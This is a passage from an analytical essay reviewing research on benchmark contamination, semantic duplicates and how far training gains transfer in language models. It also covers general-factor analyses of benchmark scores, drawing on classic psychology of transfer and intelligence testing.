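| Similar text | – | 22.9 | – |

On MBPP, training on exact copies improved performance almost only on the practised exercises, much as practice with ten letters in Logan and Klapp's alphabet arithmetic helped almost only with those letters. Semantic duplicates helped less with the practised half but more with the other half, and the HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points. That gain was not shallow by the study's own definition. The earlier version suggests that the alternative solutions were varied enough to require some generalization. This is plausible because a model that sees several ways to write the same function can't do well by memorising one of them.

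The 7.2-point gain on unpractised MBPP exercises may be due to chance. Assuming the two scores in each comparison are independent, it is only 1.5 times its standard error, while the gain on HumanEval is about 2.2 times its standard error. Surprisingly, the evidence that practice spread to HumanEval is therefore stronger than the evidence that it spread to the rest of MBPP.

On ZebraLogic, training on any one of three kinds of rewording made little difference, but training on all three combined lowered scores by more than 8 points. Spiesberger and colleagues tentatively suggest that so many changes took both the puzzles and the teacher's reasoning too far from the original test. Training on similar text, mostly easier puzzles of the same kind, lowered the score by 14 points. Training on related material can therefore lower scores. The 1901 theory allows for this but gives no way to predict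 it.

ARC-Challenge is a poor control for these puzzles, because a model could become much better at grid puzzles without learning any science. The split into halves was also unreliable. The researchers found exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data, so the model had already trained on many of the "unpractised" ones.

That leak may have raised Olmo 3's published ZebraLogic score, which rose from 28.4 to 32.9 percent during reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues think the copies probably caused the increase. But the score had already risen from 18 to 28.4 percent in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so ordinary improvement could account for some or all of the later 4.5 points.

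### Duplicates at a realistic rate

In these experiments the model trained only on material for one benchmark, while real training data contains much else. To estimate the share of duplicates in real training data, Spiesberger and colleagues returned to MBPP. For a typical exercise, about 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of training texts were duplicates, or roughly 4 per 10,000 training texts (0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004).

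They then trained three models on 10,000 examples of ordinary fine-tuning data. In one version, they replaced 500 examples with reworded MuSR mysteries, four for each of 125 test items. In another, they used four exact copies of each item instead. The unmodified version served as an active control. The table gives scores after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Half | Clean | Reworded | Exact copies |
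|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Practised | 52.5 | 69.4 | 75.5 |
| Olmo-3-7B | Unpractised | 51.0 | 62.4 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Practised | 60.4 | 73.6 | 99.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unpractised | 59.0 | 68.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Practised | 62.3 | 77.6 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Unpractised | 63.3 | 74.7 | 75.0 |

On unpractised mysteries, the models trained on rewordings scored 10 to 11 points higher than those trained on clean data. Alibaba's Qwen models also learned the exact copies almost perfectly, which left a gap of 25 points or more between the practised and unpractised halves. With rewordings, the gap was only 3 to 5 points. A twin test would therefore easily detect leaked exact copies but could miss leaked rewordings.

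The gain appeared in Olmo only after a lot of repetition. After five passes, the reworded and clean versions were level on unpractised items, and part of the later gap arose because the clean version fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent. The gain was clearer in the Qwen models, where the reworded versions already led the clean ones by 5 and 13 points after five passes. The significance tests account for differences between questions but not between training runs, so a second run of each model would make the result more convincing.

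The experiment's rate of duplicates may also be too high. If each of the 257 exercises in MBPP's cleaned-up test set had 4 duplicates per 10,000 examples, duplicates would make up about a tenth of all the training data, unless many examples matched several exercises at once. Spiesberger and colleagues call their estimate conservative, but a tenth seems high. The rate also comes from beginners' programming exercises. The researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR mysteries, so the experiment shows what would happen if duplicates of mysteries were as common in training data as duplicates of simple Python functions.

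The control, True Detective, was again not very informative. Olmo stayed near chance on it, while Qwen3-8B improved modestly after training on rewordings, so its gain may not have been entirely shallow.

### How many copies it takes

Researchers have varied the amount of contamination more thoroughly with exact copies than with reworded questions, because exact copies are easier to make and count. In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in the training data. They trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb for using computing power efficiently. The table gives accuracy by the number of copies.

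| Parameters | No copies | 4 | 12 | 32 | 144 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Training on four copies of each test question raised the smallest model's score by 6 points and the largest model's by nearly 16. Larger models needed fewer repetitions to remember an answer, even though they also trained on more text, which gave them more opportunity to forget it.

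Multiple-choice tests are especially sensitive to a few copies of the test in the training data. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) instead used competition mathematics problems that require a written solution. They trained separate models of 34 to 344 million parameters for each number of copies, from zero to 3,162. Ten copies or fewer had almost no effect on scores, but at around 100 copies scores jumped to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2 percent of its training data.

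The difference makes sense because a multiple-choice answer only requires the right option to become slightly more probable than the others, whereas reciting a memorised solution requires a model to reproduce many tokens in a row. If the model has a 95 percent chance of staying on the remembered text at each token, it has a 0.6 percent chance of doing so for 100 tokens. At 99.9 percent per token, the chance is 90 percent. Consistent with this, sampling tokens more randomly cut the most contaminated models' scores by a factor of up to 40, but only roughly halved the scores of models that had seen few copies.

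Scores can also hide what a model has absorbed. Schaeffer and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the official solutions, using the loss, which is lower when the model gives the right tokens higher probability. They fitted the equation

L = E + K · C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, K and α describe how the loss falls as computing power grows, and E is the floor that no amount of computing power would get below. A single copy of the test was enough to bring most models below the estimated floor for clean data. Taken literally, one copy was worth more than unlimited computing power. But a floor extrapolated from models this small could be much too high, and the scores of models with one copy hardly changed.

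When the researchers reworded the mathematics problems or changed the numbers, accuracy fell to between 0 and 0.04 percent at every dose they report, so these models had only memorised text. Olmo 3, by contrast, also improved on new mysteries after training on exact copies of MuSR. The mathematics models could solve almost none of the problems to begin with, and they trained on the official solutions without a teacher's further explanations. What transfers from an identical set of items therefore depends partly on what the learner can already do.

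### Whether the advantage fades

A leak early in training may matter much less by the end. Bordt and colleagues inserted copies of test questions near the start of a small model's training, then continued with fresh text. After five times the standard amount of further text, even questions that had appeared 144 times gave no measurable advantage. They found a similar effect in OLMo-7B, an earlier relative of Olmo 3. Four copies raised its scores by an average of 17 points, but 87 percent of that gain disappeared over the next 13 percent of the remaining training, leaving about 2 points.

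Schaeffer and colleagues also found that fresh data weakened the effect of copies. Both results come from models that had not yet gone through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, which can restore a faded advantage.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, inserted five copies of the GSM8K and MBPP test questions into the first 2 billion tokens of a 25-billion-token training run. By the end of the run, the contaminated models scored about the same as clean ones. They then trained both kinds of model further on practice questions that did not include the test, and in nearly every case the contaminated models again scored higher, by 2 to 4 points.

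The type of further training affected how far the advantage spread. After fine-tuning on worked solutions, the contaminated models led only on the leaked tests. After reinforcement learning, they also led, by a smaller margin, on two control benchmarks, HumanEval and GSMPlus. Huan and colleagues found a similar difference between the two types of training.

These leads are small. On a test as long as GSM8K, two equally good models that each get about half of the questions right will differ by nearly 4 points or more by chance about one time in twenty. The similar pattern across four models is more convincing than any single lead. GSMPlus is also a questionable control because it consists of edited GSM8K questions. If a model was trained on the originals, its gain on GSMPlus might still come from overlap with training items rather than general skill.

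None of these studies tested whether the benefit of semantic duplicates fades. There is some reason to think it would last longer, since Spiesberger and colleagues found MBPP duplicates in every stage of Olmo 3's training data. In experiments by Bordt and colleagues, examples that recurred throughout training left the strongest trace, even compared with examples concentrated near the end.

### Practising everything

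Someone could accept all these results and still argue that they don't matter. If developers can put every common task into the training data, a model will be useful even if it generalizes poorly, because users will rarely ask for anything else. Some developers are moving in this direction. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes training data with 259 million artificial programming tasks and written reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems. The largest model in the family scores 93.8 percent on MBPP, about twice Olmo 3's score before it was trained on the duplicates.

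Spiesberger and colleagues call the objection valid but reply that developers who take this approach should say so, because people usually read a test score on the assumption that the test differs from the training data. They add that even a model that perfectly fills every gap between practised examples may not be able to handle problems outside their range. They also warn against using their results to dismiss AI progress, since they think the gains are partly shallow, "not that they are illusory".

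The objection is convincing for someone who wants short Python functions, but less so when people use a benchmark to predict performance on other work. Suppose users care about 100 kinds of task, and training covers 60 of them thoroughly. A model scores 90 percent on those and 40 percent on the rest, for an average of 70. If the benchmark's writers draw questions only from the well-covered kinds, the published score is 90, and a user with one of the other 40 kinds of task will expect 90 percent and get 40.

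## Measuring how far learning carries from one programming problem

Spiesberger and colleagues tested their models on the other half of the practised benchmark and on a control benchmark, with no tests of intermediate similarity. In *The Generalization Spectrum*, the June 2026 study from the first section, Zhang and colleagues (not the group that made GSM1k) used five levels of test, each defined by what a test problem still shares with a practised one. They took 64 problems from programming competitions and prepared a matching test at every level.

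### One problem at five distances

One practised problem describes a maze with two rows of up to 100,000 cells, which switch between solid ground and lava. After each change, the program must report whether a player can walk from the first cell of the top row to the last cell of the bottom row. A fast solution keeps count of the pairs of lava cells, one in each row, that touch at a side or a corner, instead of searching for a path each time. The way is blocked whenever at least one such pair exists.

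| Level | What the test still shares | Test for the maze problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same problem | Everything | Solve the maze problem in Python |
| New language | Story, solution and family | Solve the maze problem in C++ |
| New story | Solution and family | A trolley crosses two parallel railway lines whose segments close and reopen |
| Same family | Broad type of algorithm | Find the fewest buses needed to travel between two cities |
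| Unrelated | Nothing by design | Decide whether a network has a path of exactly k steps after gaining one link |

GPT-5.2 wrote the new stories. Gemini 3 Pro then solved each one without seeing the original, and its program had to pass the original problem's tests. This is a stronger check than asking an AI judge whether one problem would help with another.

Each level removes one more shared feature, which avoids the need to weigh different kinds of distance against each other, as Barnett and Ceci's nine dimensions require. But the steps may differ greatly in size, and Zhang and colleagues did not count the features that remain shared, whereas Singley and Anderson counted shared editing rules. "Same family" is also a loose match, based on six broad groups such as graph problems and string problems. The maze and bus problems both count as graph problems, but the trick with touching lava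 cells doesn't help plan a bus journey. About 17 percent of the unrelated problems fall in the same group as the practised one by chance, so the last two levels may hardly differ.

### Comparing methods at equal recall

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small model from Alibaba, in several ways, including imitation of worked Python solutions and reinforcement learning that rewarded programs for passing all the tests.

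A method that taught the model to solve more of the practised problems would probably also do better on new versions, so the researchers saved copies throughout training and compared those that solved about the same share of the practised problems. Imitation reached 69 percent after 1,900 steps, and reinforcement learning reached 71 percent after 220. The table gives the percentage of correct programs at those steps.

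| Training | Same problem | New language | New story | Same family | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 24 | 29 | 24 | 22 |
| Imitation of worked solutions | 69 | 44 | 29 | 18 | 20 |
| Imitation of the model's own correct solutions | 71 | 40 | 31 | 31 | 33 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71 | 63 | 43 | 32 | 34 |

Imitation of worked solutions gained 20 points in the new language and none with the new story, and the model got slightly worse on distant problems. Reinforcement learning gained 38 points in the new language, 14 with the new story, and 8 and 12 on the two distant levels. (The researchers calculated gains before rounding.)

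They also divide each gain by the room for improvement. The untrained model failed 76 percent of the problems in the new language, so a gain of 38 points is half of what was possible. The relative gains for reinforcement learning were 50.5, 19.9, 11.1 and 15.5 percent, from the new language to unrelated problems. The near–far gap is the average of the first two minus the average of the last two:

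(50.5 + 19.9)/2 − (11.1 + 15.5)/2 = 35.2 − 13.3 = 21.9

Imitation of worked solutions has a gap of only 18.4, even though it transferred less at every distance. A small gap can mean either that the gains extended to distant problems or that the gains on nearby problems were small.

### What the distant problems reveal

The scores on unrelated problems cast some doubt on the new-story result. Reinforcement learning led imitation of worked solutions by 14 points on problems with new stories, problems from the same family and unrelated problems alike. If it had taught the model more about the solution to the maze, its lead should have been larger on the trolley problem than on a problem about something else. Its own gains were also similar, at 14 points with new stories and 12 on unrelated problems. At about 60 percent recall, unrelated problems gained 13 points, compared with 10 for new stories.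 Much of the improvement may therefore be general, perhaps in checking programs or finishing within the length limit.

A larger run, with 256 practised problems, gives better evidence that particular solutions carried over. Reinforcement learning still led in the new language and, by a smaller margin, with new stories, but all the methods scored about the same on the two distant tests. A general improvement can't explain a lead that appears only on close versions of the practised problems. The larger run also suggests that reinforcement learning's advantage on the distant tests in the smaller run is not dependable.

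GPT-5.2 sorted the failed programs by cause. On the original problems, failures from choosing the wrong algorithm fell from 116 to 62 after imitation and to 44 after reinforcement learning. When the same problems had new stories, these failures fell from 177 to 172 after imitation and to 125 after reinforcement learning. The model trained by imitation had mostly learned which algorithm went with which wording.

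The third row of the table separates the effect of imitation from the effect of whose solutions the model imitated. When the model imitated its own correct programs, it did almost as well on distant problems as after reinforcement learning. Copying someone else's solutions also seems to have damaged its C++. Afterwards, 17.6 percent of its C++ programs failed to compile and so could not run, compared with 6.8 percent after it imitated its own. This supports the first section's reply to Huan and colleagues' experiment, that two copies of a model can practise different things on the same questions.

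Faster learning sometimes transferred to fewer problems. When the researchers added a hint about the algorithm during reinforcement learning, the model reached 60 percent recall in 60 or 70 steps instead of 170. Compared with training without hints, it did about as well on close versions of the problem but solved fewer problems from the same family, 22 or 23 percent instead of 33 percent.

Zhang and colleagues repeated the main experiment on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. At about 50 percent recall, reinforcement learning gained 9 points with new stories and imitation gained 4. Both models are small, and competition programming is unusual in that a computer can check every answer. The same levels might give a different pattern in essay writing or in a much larger model.

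### An example in the prompt

A model can also use an example without any training. When Zhang and colleagues put the practised problem and its solution in the prompt, the model solved 65 percent of problems that repeated the example exactly and 63 percent of the new-story versions. It solved only 17 percent of problems from the same family, fewer than with no example.

A hint that the two problems had the same logic raised the model's new-story score from 64 to 72 percent when the example contained only code. A hint helped Gick and Holyoak's participants far more. The model usually made the connection without the hint, but its task was easier because the relevant example came immediately before the question.

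The researchers also tested whether software could match each retold problem to its original among all 64 examples. An embedding search, the kind that Spiesberger and colleagues used to look for duplicates, matched only 47.5 percent correctly. A language model given all 64 examples matched all of the retold problems correctly. If a search of millions of training texts uses embeddings to pick candidates, it could therefore miss many duplicates that have new stories.

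### Letter puzzles for children, adults and models

To compare transfer in people and models directly, researchers need a task that both can do. Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues used letter puzzles in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?* (2026). For example, if `a b` changes to `a c`, what should `g h` change to? Most people answer `g i`, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

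The same five puzzles appeared in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet, and an invented alphabet of keyboard symbols. For example, in the symbol version, `* @` changes to `* %`, so `~ $` should change to `~ {`. The ordered list of letters or symbols was always in view. The participants were 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults, and four models from 2024, each of which took about 55 versions of the test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

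| Participants | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The people did equally well in all three alphabets, while every model did worse as the alphabet became less familiar. GPT-4o scored 23 points higher than the children on Latin letters but 19 points lower on symbols. Anyone using a benchmark with only Latin letters to predict performance on new alphabets would have ranked GPT-4o and the children in the wrong order.

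Stevenson and colleagues then tested the parts of the task separately. All four models could repeat a symbol when the puzzle required it, but they struggled to move backwards or two places forwards in the symbol list, which depends on the order of the alphabet. When asked directly which symbol came before or after another, Claude 3.5 did well in all three alphabets, but it often failed to use this knowledge in the puzzles.

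The comparison was somewhat uneven. The models had to answer in at most 10 tokens, so they could not work through the list in writing. They also saw the names of the Greek letters, while people saw the letters themselves. Some of the answers marked wrong also follow a defensible rule. Changing `g h` to `g c`, for instance, copies the new letter from the example. GPT-4o did this in 13 percent of its answers, while no adult or child did.

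In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) ran a related test on five newer models. They scrambled the 26 Latin letters and gave each model 1,200 puzzles. Half the puzzles used neighbouring letters and half used letters two places apart.

| Model | Neighbouring letters | Two places apart |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2 | 97.3 |
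| Kimi K3 | 90.5 | 85.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.7 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3 | 62.7 |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7 | 29.5 |

GPT-5.4's scores show that an unfamiliar alphabet is no longer an obstacle for at least one language model. But Long and colleagues did not use Stevenson's puzzles, test any people, or include the ordinary alphabet. Without scores on the ordinary alphabet, we cannot tell how much GLM-5.3 lost because the order was new and how much because it is poor at such puzzles in general.

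### Reward training across subjects

Zhang and colleagues studied only competition programming. In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train separate copies of a small base model on mathematics, science, logic or puzzles, with 5,000 problems for each. They then tested every copy in all four domains. The logic problems were about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

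| Trained on | Mathematics test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

Practice on puzzles about liars and truth-tellers raised the model's mathematics score almost as much as practice on mathematics did, but practice on mathematics improved its puzzle score little. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model had already learned a lot of mathematics from its original training text, and that any kind of reward training brought it out.

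Some of the apparent transfer may come from practice in finishing an answer properly, an element that all four subjects share. The science test offers four options per question, so guessing should give about 25 percent, but the copies started at only 8 to 11 percent, probably because many of their answers were in a form that the scoring program could not read. The score was 19.6 percent after training on mathematics and 21.5 percent after logic, both still below guessing. Testing a copy trained only to give answers in the right form would show how much of the transfer comes from this practice.

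The same caution applies to *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), which reports that rewarding a base model for good replies to chat prompts improved its mathematics and programming nearly as much as training it on mathematics did.

Stronger evidence for far transfer comes from a model that had already learned to answer questions. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) took a fine-tuned version of Olmo 3 and trained it further only on logic puzzles. The share of hard mathematics problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16 to 36 percent. They attribute part of this gain to chains of calculating and then checking, which are as useful in mathematics as in puzzles. Imitating puzzle solutions contributed 7 of those 20 percentage points, so learning by imitation can also carry over to other kinds of problem. In *Counterexample Generation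 via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), however, training in finding counterexamples helped with other mathematics tests only once reinforcement learning began.

### When reward training does harm

Later training can also undo earlier gains. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on science scored 38.3 percent on the science test. Further training on mathematics cut this to 25.4 percent, about the level of guessing. When the model trained on mathematics first, its final science score was 40.8 percent. As with Tetzlaff's text-editor commands, the order mattered even though the material was the same.

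How far learning carries also depends on the starting model. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Google Gemma model on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many tests in other subjects one improved while the other got worse.

They explain this by dividing a solution into choosing an approach and carrying it out. Suppose a model uses approach A in 50 percent of its attempts, B in 30 percent and C in 20 percent, and only A and B work on the practised problems. In the simplest version of their theory, training eliminates C and leaves A and B in their old proportions, so the model then uses A in 50/80, or 62.5 percent, of its attempts. If it carries out every approach correctly, its success rate rises from 50 to 62.5 percent on a new task that only A can solve, and falls from 20 percent to zero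 on one that only C can solve. The effect of training on a new task therefore depends on how often the model used each approach beforehand.

To test the idea, Cheng and colleagues compared the Qwen model's answers to 240 questions before and after training, using 16 answers per question. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, as the theory would predict. About 13 percent of the later answers used an approach missing from the earlier ones, though a larger sample from before training might have included it. They did not make the same comparison for Gemma, so their explanation of why the two models moved in opposite directions remains untested.

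### From one simulated world to another

Developers increasingly train models as agents, which take a series of actions and respond to the results. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models in one of five simulated environments and tested them in the other four. Their larger model, with 7 billion parameters, gained an average of 41.5 points in its training environment and 3.4 points in the others, a transfer ratio of about 0.08.

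The average masks some large gains and losses. Training on a question-answering task with a search engine raised the score in an online shop from 28.6 to 47.1. Xi and colleagues suggest this is because both tasks require the agent to write good searches and pick out the useful results. Training in BabyAI, a simple grid world, cut the shop score to 10.3. They think the model came to depend on the list of available actions that BabyAI gives at every step, which the shop does not provide. They proposed both explanations after seeing the scores. Removing the list from BabyAI and training again would test the second.

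How similar two tasks look may be a poor guide to transfer between them. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, found that Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, prepared a model for a simulated science laboratory better than a simulated household did. The household seems much more like the laboratory than Sokoban does, since the agent handles objects in rooms in both. Across four environments, transfer correlated with how much information the agent had to read at each step and how much planning it had to do.

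Four environments are too few to establish such a pattern, but Liu and colleagues also tested it experimentally. They added irrelevant details to the descriptions that the agent read during training, without changing the task, and its results in other environments consistently improved. The agent may have learned to ignore irrelevant details, which would help in almost any environment.

### A rule learned on coloured balls

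Wang and Xu (2026), in *ALLOCBENCH*, presented the same decision in different ways. A model sees 60 items, one at a time, each belonging to one of eight types, of which three are common and five are rare. It may keep up to three types, and it earns a point each time a kept type appears, starting with the item on which it makes the choice. Waiting for a type to appear twice loses one point, while using a choice on a rare type loses about 15, so the model should usually pass the first time a type appears.

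The researchers first presented the items as coloured balls. Before reinforcement learning, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters made 74 percent of its choices on a type's first appearance; afterward, it made 6 percent of them that early. The trained model also waited longer to choose when the items were coins in a treasure chest or arrows in a quiver. It lost this habit when the items were mathematics problems, even though it still only had to keep or skip each problem, not solve it.

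A ball's colour is obvious, but a model has to work out the type of a mathematics problem from its text. Wang and Xu report that models rarely confused the types, but the extra work could still have hurt this model's performance. Labelling each problem with its type would separate the two explanations. The result also comes from a single training run.

Stronger models carried the habit further before losing it. Claude Opus 4.8 made 4 percent of its choices at first sight with balls and none with mathematics problems, but 92 percent when it had to write a program for each type it kept. GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran with its reasoning switched off, made 39 percent of its choices at first sight in that version, and 100 percent when the programs also had to work. A test with coloured balls would have made both models look much more careful with a limited budget than they are when they write software.

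## Signs of general skill: correlations between tests and work outside them

The training experiments mostly show where gains stop, so the case for general skill rests on other evidence. AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. In November 2026, a mathematician also used an AI model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and that proof could not have been in any training data.

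### A neater test

In 1901, Thorndike and Woodworth described correlation as a "much neater and more convenient" way to look for transfer than training people and testing them again. If practice at arithmetic improves spelling, people who have improved at arithmetic should spell better than average, so the two scores should correlate. If the scores don't correlate, Thorndike and Woodworth argued, there has been no transfer. They cited Naomi Norsworthy of Teachers College, who had found no correlation between accuracy in noticing misspelled words and accuracy in multiplication.

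They also saw that a correlation proves much less, because people may have an inborn capacity for both tasks even if practice at one has never helped with the other.

A low correlation is also inconclusive evidence against general skill. A correlation reflects only differences between people. If every pupil gets the same arithmetic practice, and it raises every spelling score by ten points, the correlation between the two subjects stays the same. Unreliable tests can also lower a correlation. If half of the variation in each of two tests is luck, even a perfect relationship between the underlying abilities will produce a correlation of only 0.5.

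In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that scores on different mental tests generally correlate positively. To explain the pattern, he proposed a general factor, a single statistical dimension that accounts for much of the correlation. Researchers now look for a general factor in AI models by treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a mental test.

### One dimension in the scores

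Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at one setting, such as high or low reasoning effort. Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.79. The table compares this analysis with those in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026).

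| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of total variance on the first dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90.0% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |

In people, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent. The AI figures look impressive beside that, but they add little to the average correlation. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first dimension's share is

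share = (1 + (k − 1)r) / k

With 12 tests and r = 0.79, this gives 81 percent, close to Zhu's result. Using fewer tests also raises the share. Five tests that correlate at 0.5 give 60 percent, while twelve give 54. The studies are not independent, since two of them took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis.

The number of factors depends partly on the rule for counting them. Zhu kept one factor, but describes an earlier study of 29 models that found three and another of 60 models that found eight. Not all tests are strongly correlated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between the programming test HumanEval and MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge, although some of the paper's correlations rest on as few as five models.

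A stricter check is to predict a model's score on one benchmark from its scores on the others. Zhu did this for four benchmarks that imitate paid work. For the four taken together, the average of the other eleven scores accounted for 77 percent of the variation, and using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81 percent. The three factors did better only with the simpler, linear prediction methods, though these also fitted best. The eleven predictors always included the other three work benchmarks, so we don't know how well academic tests alone would have predicted the scores.

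### Larger and newer models

Two measures can correlate across models because some models are larger, newer or better practised than others. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, examined 19 reasoning tasks from a public leaderboard. One factor explained 72 percent of the variance that the tasks shared, and model size accounted for nearly half of the differences between models on that factor. When Kearns controlled for size, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48.

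Developers of leading models rarely publish the models' sizes, so Zhu used release date instead. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor, and removing its effect cut that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5 to 59.6 percent. The size of this drop is very uncertain, since its 95 percent interval runs from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points.

Newer models usually have better training methods and more computing power, which may well make them more capable in general. But their developers have also had longer to prepare them for popular benchmarks. Suppose that between 2024 and 2026 developers add separate practice for tests A and B, and practice for one test doesn't help with the other.

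| Model | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| First 2024 model | 30 | 40 |
| Second 2024 model | 40 | 30 |
| First 2026 model | 70 | 80 |
| Second 2026 model | 80 | 70 |

The correlation across the four models is 0.88, although nothing has transferred. Within each year, the model that is better at A is worse at B. This worry is more than theoretical, since most of the newer models' lead disappeared in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment once every model had the same practice. Comparing models released at about the same time would remove much of the effect of date, but some developers may still prepare for tests more thoroughly than others.

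### Thomson's overlapping samples

Godfrey Thomson, a British educational psychologist, argued in 1916 that a general factor can appear even if no general ability exists. He imagined that the mind has many small, independent elements and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Any two large samples will overlap, and the overlap makes the scores correlate.

Suppose there are 1,000 elements of equal importance. One test uses 640 of them, a fraction p = 0.64, and another uses 360, a fraction q = 0.36. If the samples are random, the second test should share 64 percent of its elements with the first, or about 230. The correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of the product of the two totals:

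expected correlation = pqN / √(pN × qN) = √(pq)

where N is the total number of elements. Here this is 230.4/480, or 0.48. N cancels out, so the result would be the same with a million elements.

The same formula gives the correlations between four tests that use 81, 64, 49 and 36 percent of the elements.

| | Test 2 (64%) | Test 3 (49%) | Test 4 (36%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (81%) | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
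| Test 2 (64%) | – | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Test 3 (49%) | – | – | 0.42 |

A single general ability would produce exactly these correlations if it correlated 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 with the four tests, because the correlation between any two tests would be the product of their correlations with the ability (for example, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). The general factor would account for 57.5 percent of the total variance, which is within the usual range for people. A researcher who had only the correlations could not tell whether a general ability or random overlap had produced them.

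In Thomson's model, the general factor's share equals the average fraction of elements that a test uses. A share of 75 percent or more, as in the AI studies, would require the average benchmark to use at least three quarters of everything a model can learn. That is hard to believe if an element is as narrow as a fact or a formula.

But the elements may not be independent, since larger models probably have more of nearly all of them. If every pair of elements correlates at 0.01 across models, the expected correlation between the tests with 640 and 360 elements rises from 0.48 to about 0.91, because the small correlations add up over so many pairs. Model size is then a general cause of high scores, but it is not a skill that a model could practise on one task and use on another.

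Practice experiments can provide evidence that correlations cannot. If training on the first test strengthened all 640 of its elements, it would also strengthen about 64 percent of the elements in any other test, and scores should rise on almost all of them. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on murder mysteries, its scores on six other tests barely changed. Either the training strengthened only a few elements, or benchmarks overlap much less than their correlations suggest. The first explanation seems likely, because brief fine-tuning changes a model far less than making it ten times larger.

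Thomson's argument also blurs the distinction between "general skill" and "shared elements", because an element that nearly every task uses would effectively be a general skill.

### Retaking intelligence tests

People usually score higher when they take an intelligence test again. In a 2007 meta-analysis of 64 retesting studies with nearly 27,000 people, Jan te Nijenhuis and colleagues found that the gains were smallest on the parts of the test most closely tied to the general factor. One might expect the largest gains there if people had become more intelligent. After corrections for measurement problems, the correlation between the gains and how closely each part was tied to the general factor was −1.00. The researchers concluded that the gains contained no improvement in general intelligence, which fits Thorndike's view well.

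Critics object that the method cannot support such a strong conclusion. Suppose general ability rises by 3 points, and each part also gains from practice specific to it.

| Tie to the general factor | Gain from general ability | Gain from specific practice | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 1 | 3.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 7 | 8.2 |

The correlation between the first and last columns is exactly −1, even though general ability rose. Such a correlation shows only that the specific gains shaped the pattern more than any general gain did.

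The parts also differ in how much people can improve by retaking them. Vocabulary is closely tied to the general factor, but people learn few new words by taking a test twice. Timed puzzles are often less closely tied to it, and people can get faster at them just by remembering how they work. The finding is still good evidence that a higher score on a repeated test need not mean higher general ability, and benchmark scores probably have the same problem.

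### Rating what each question demands

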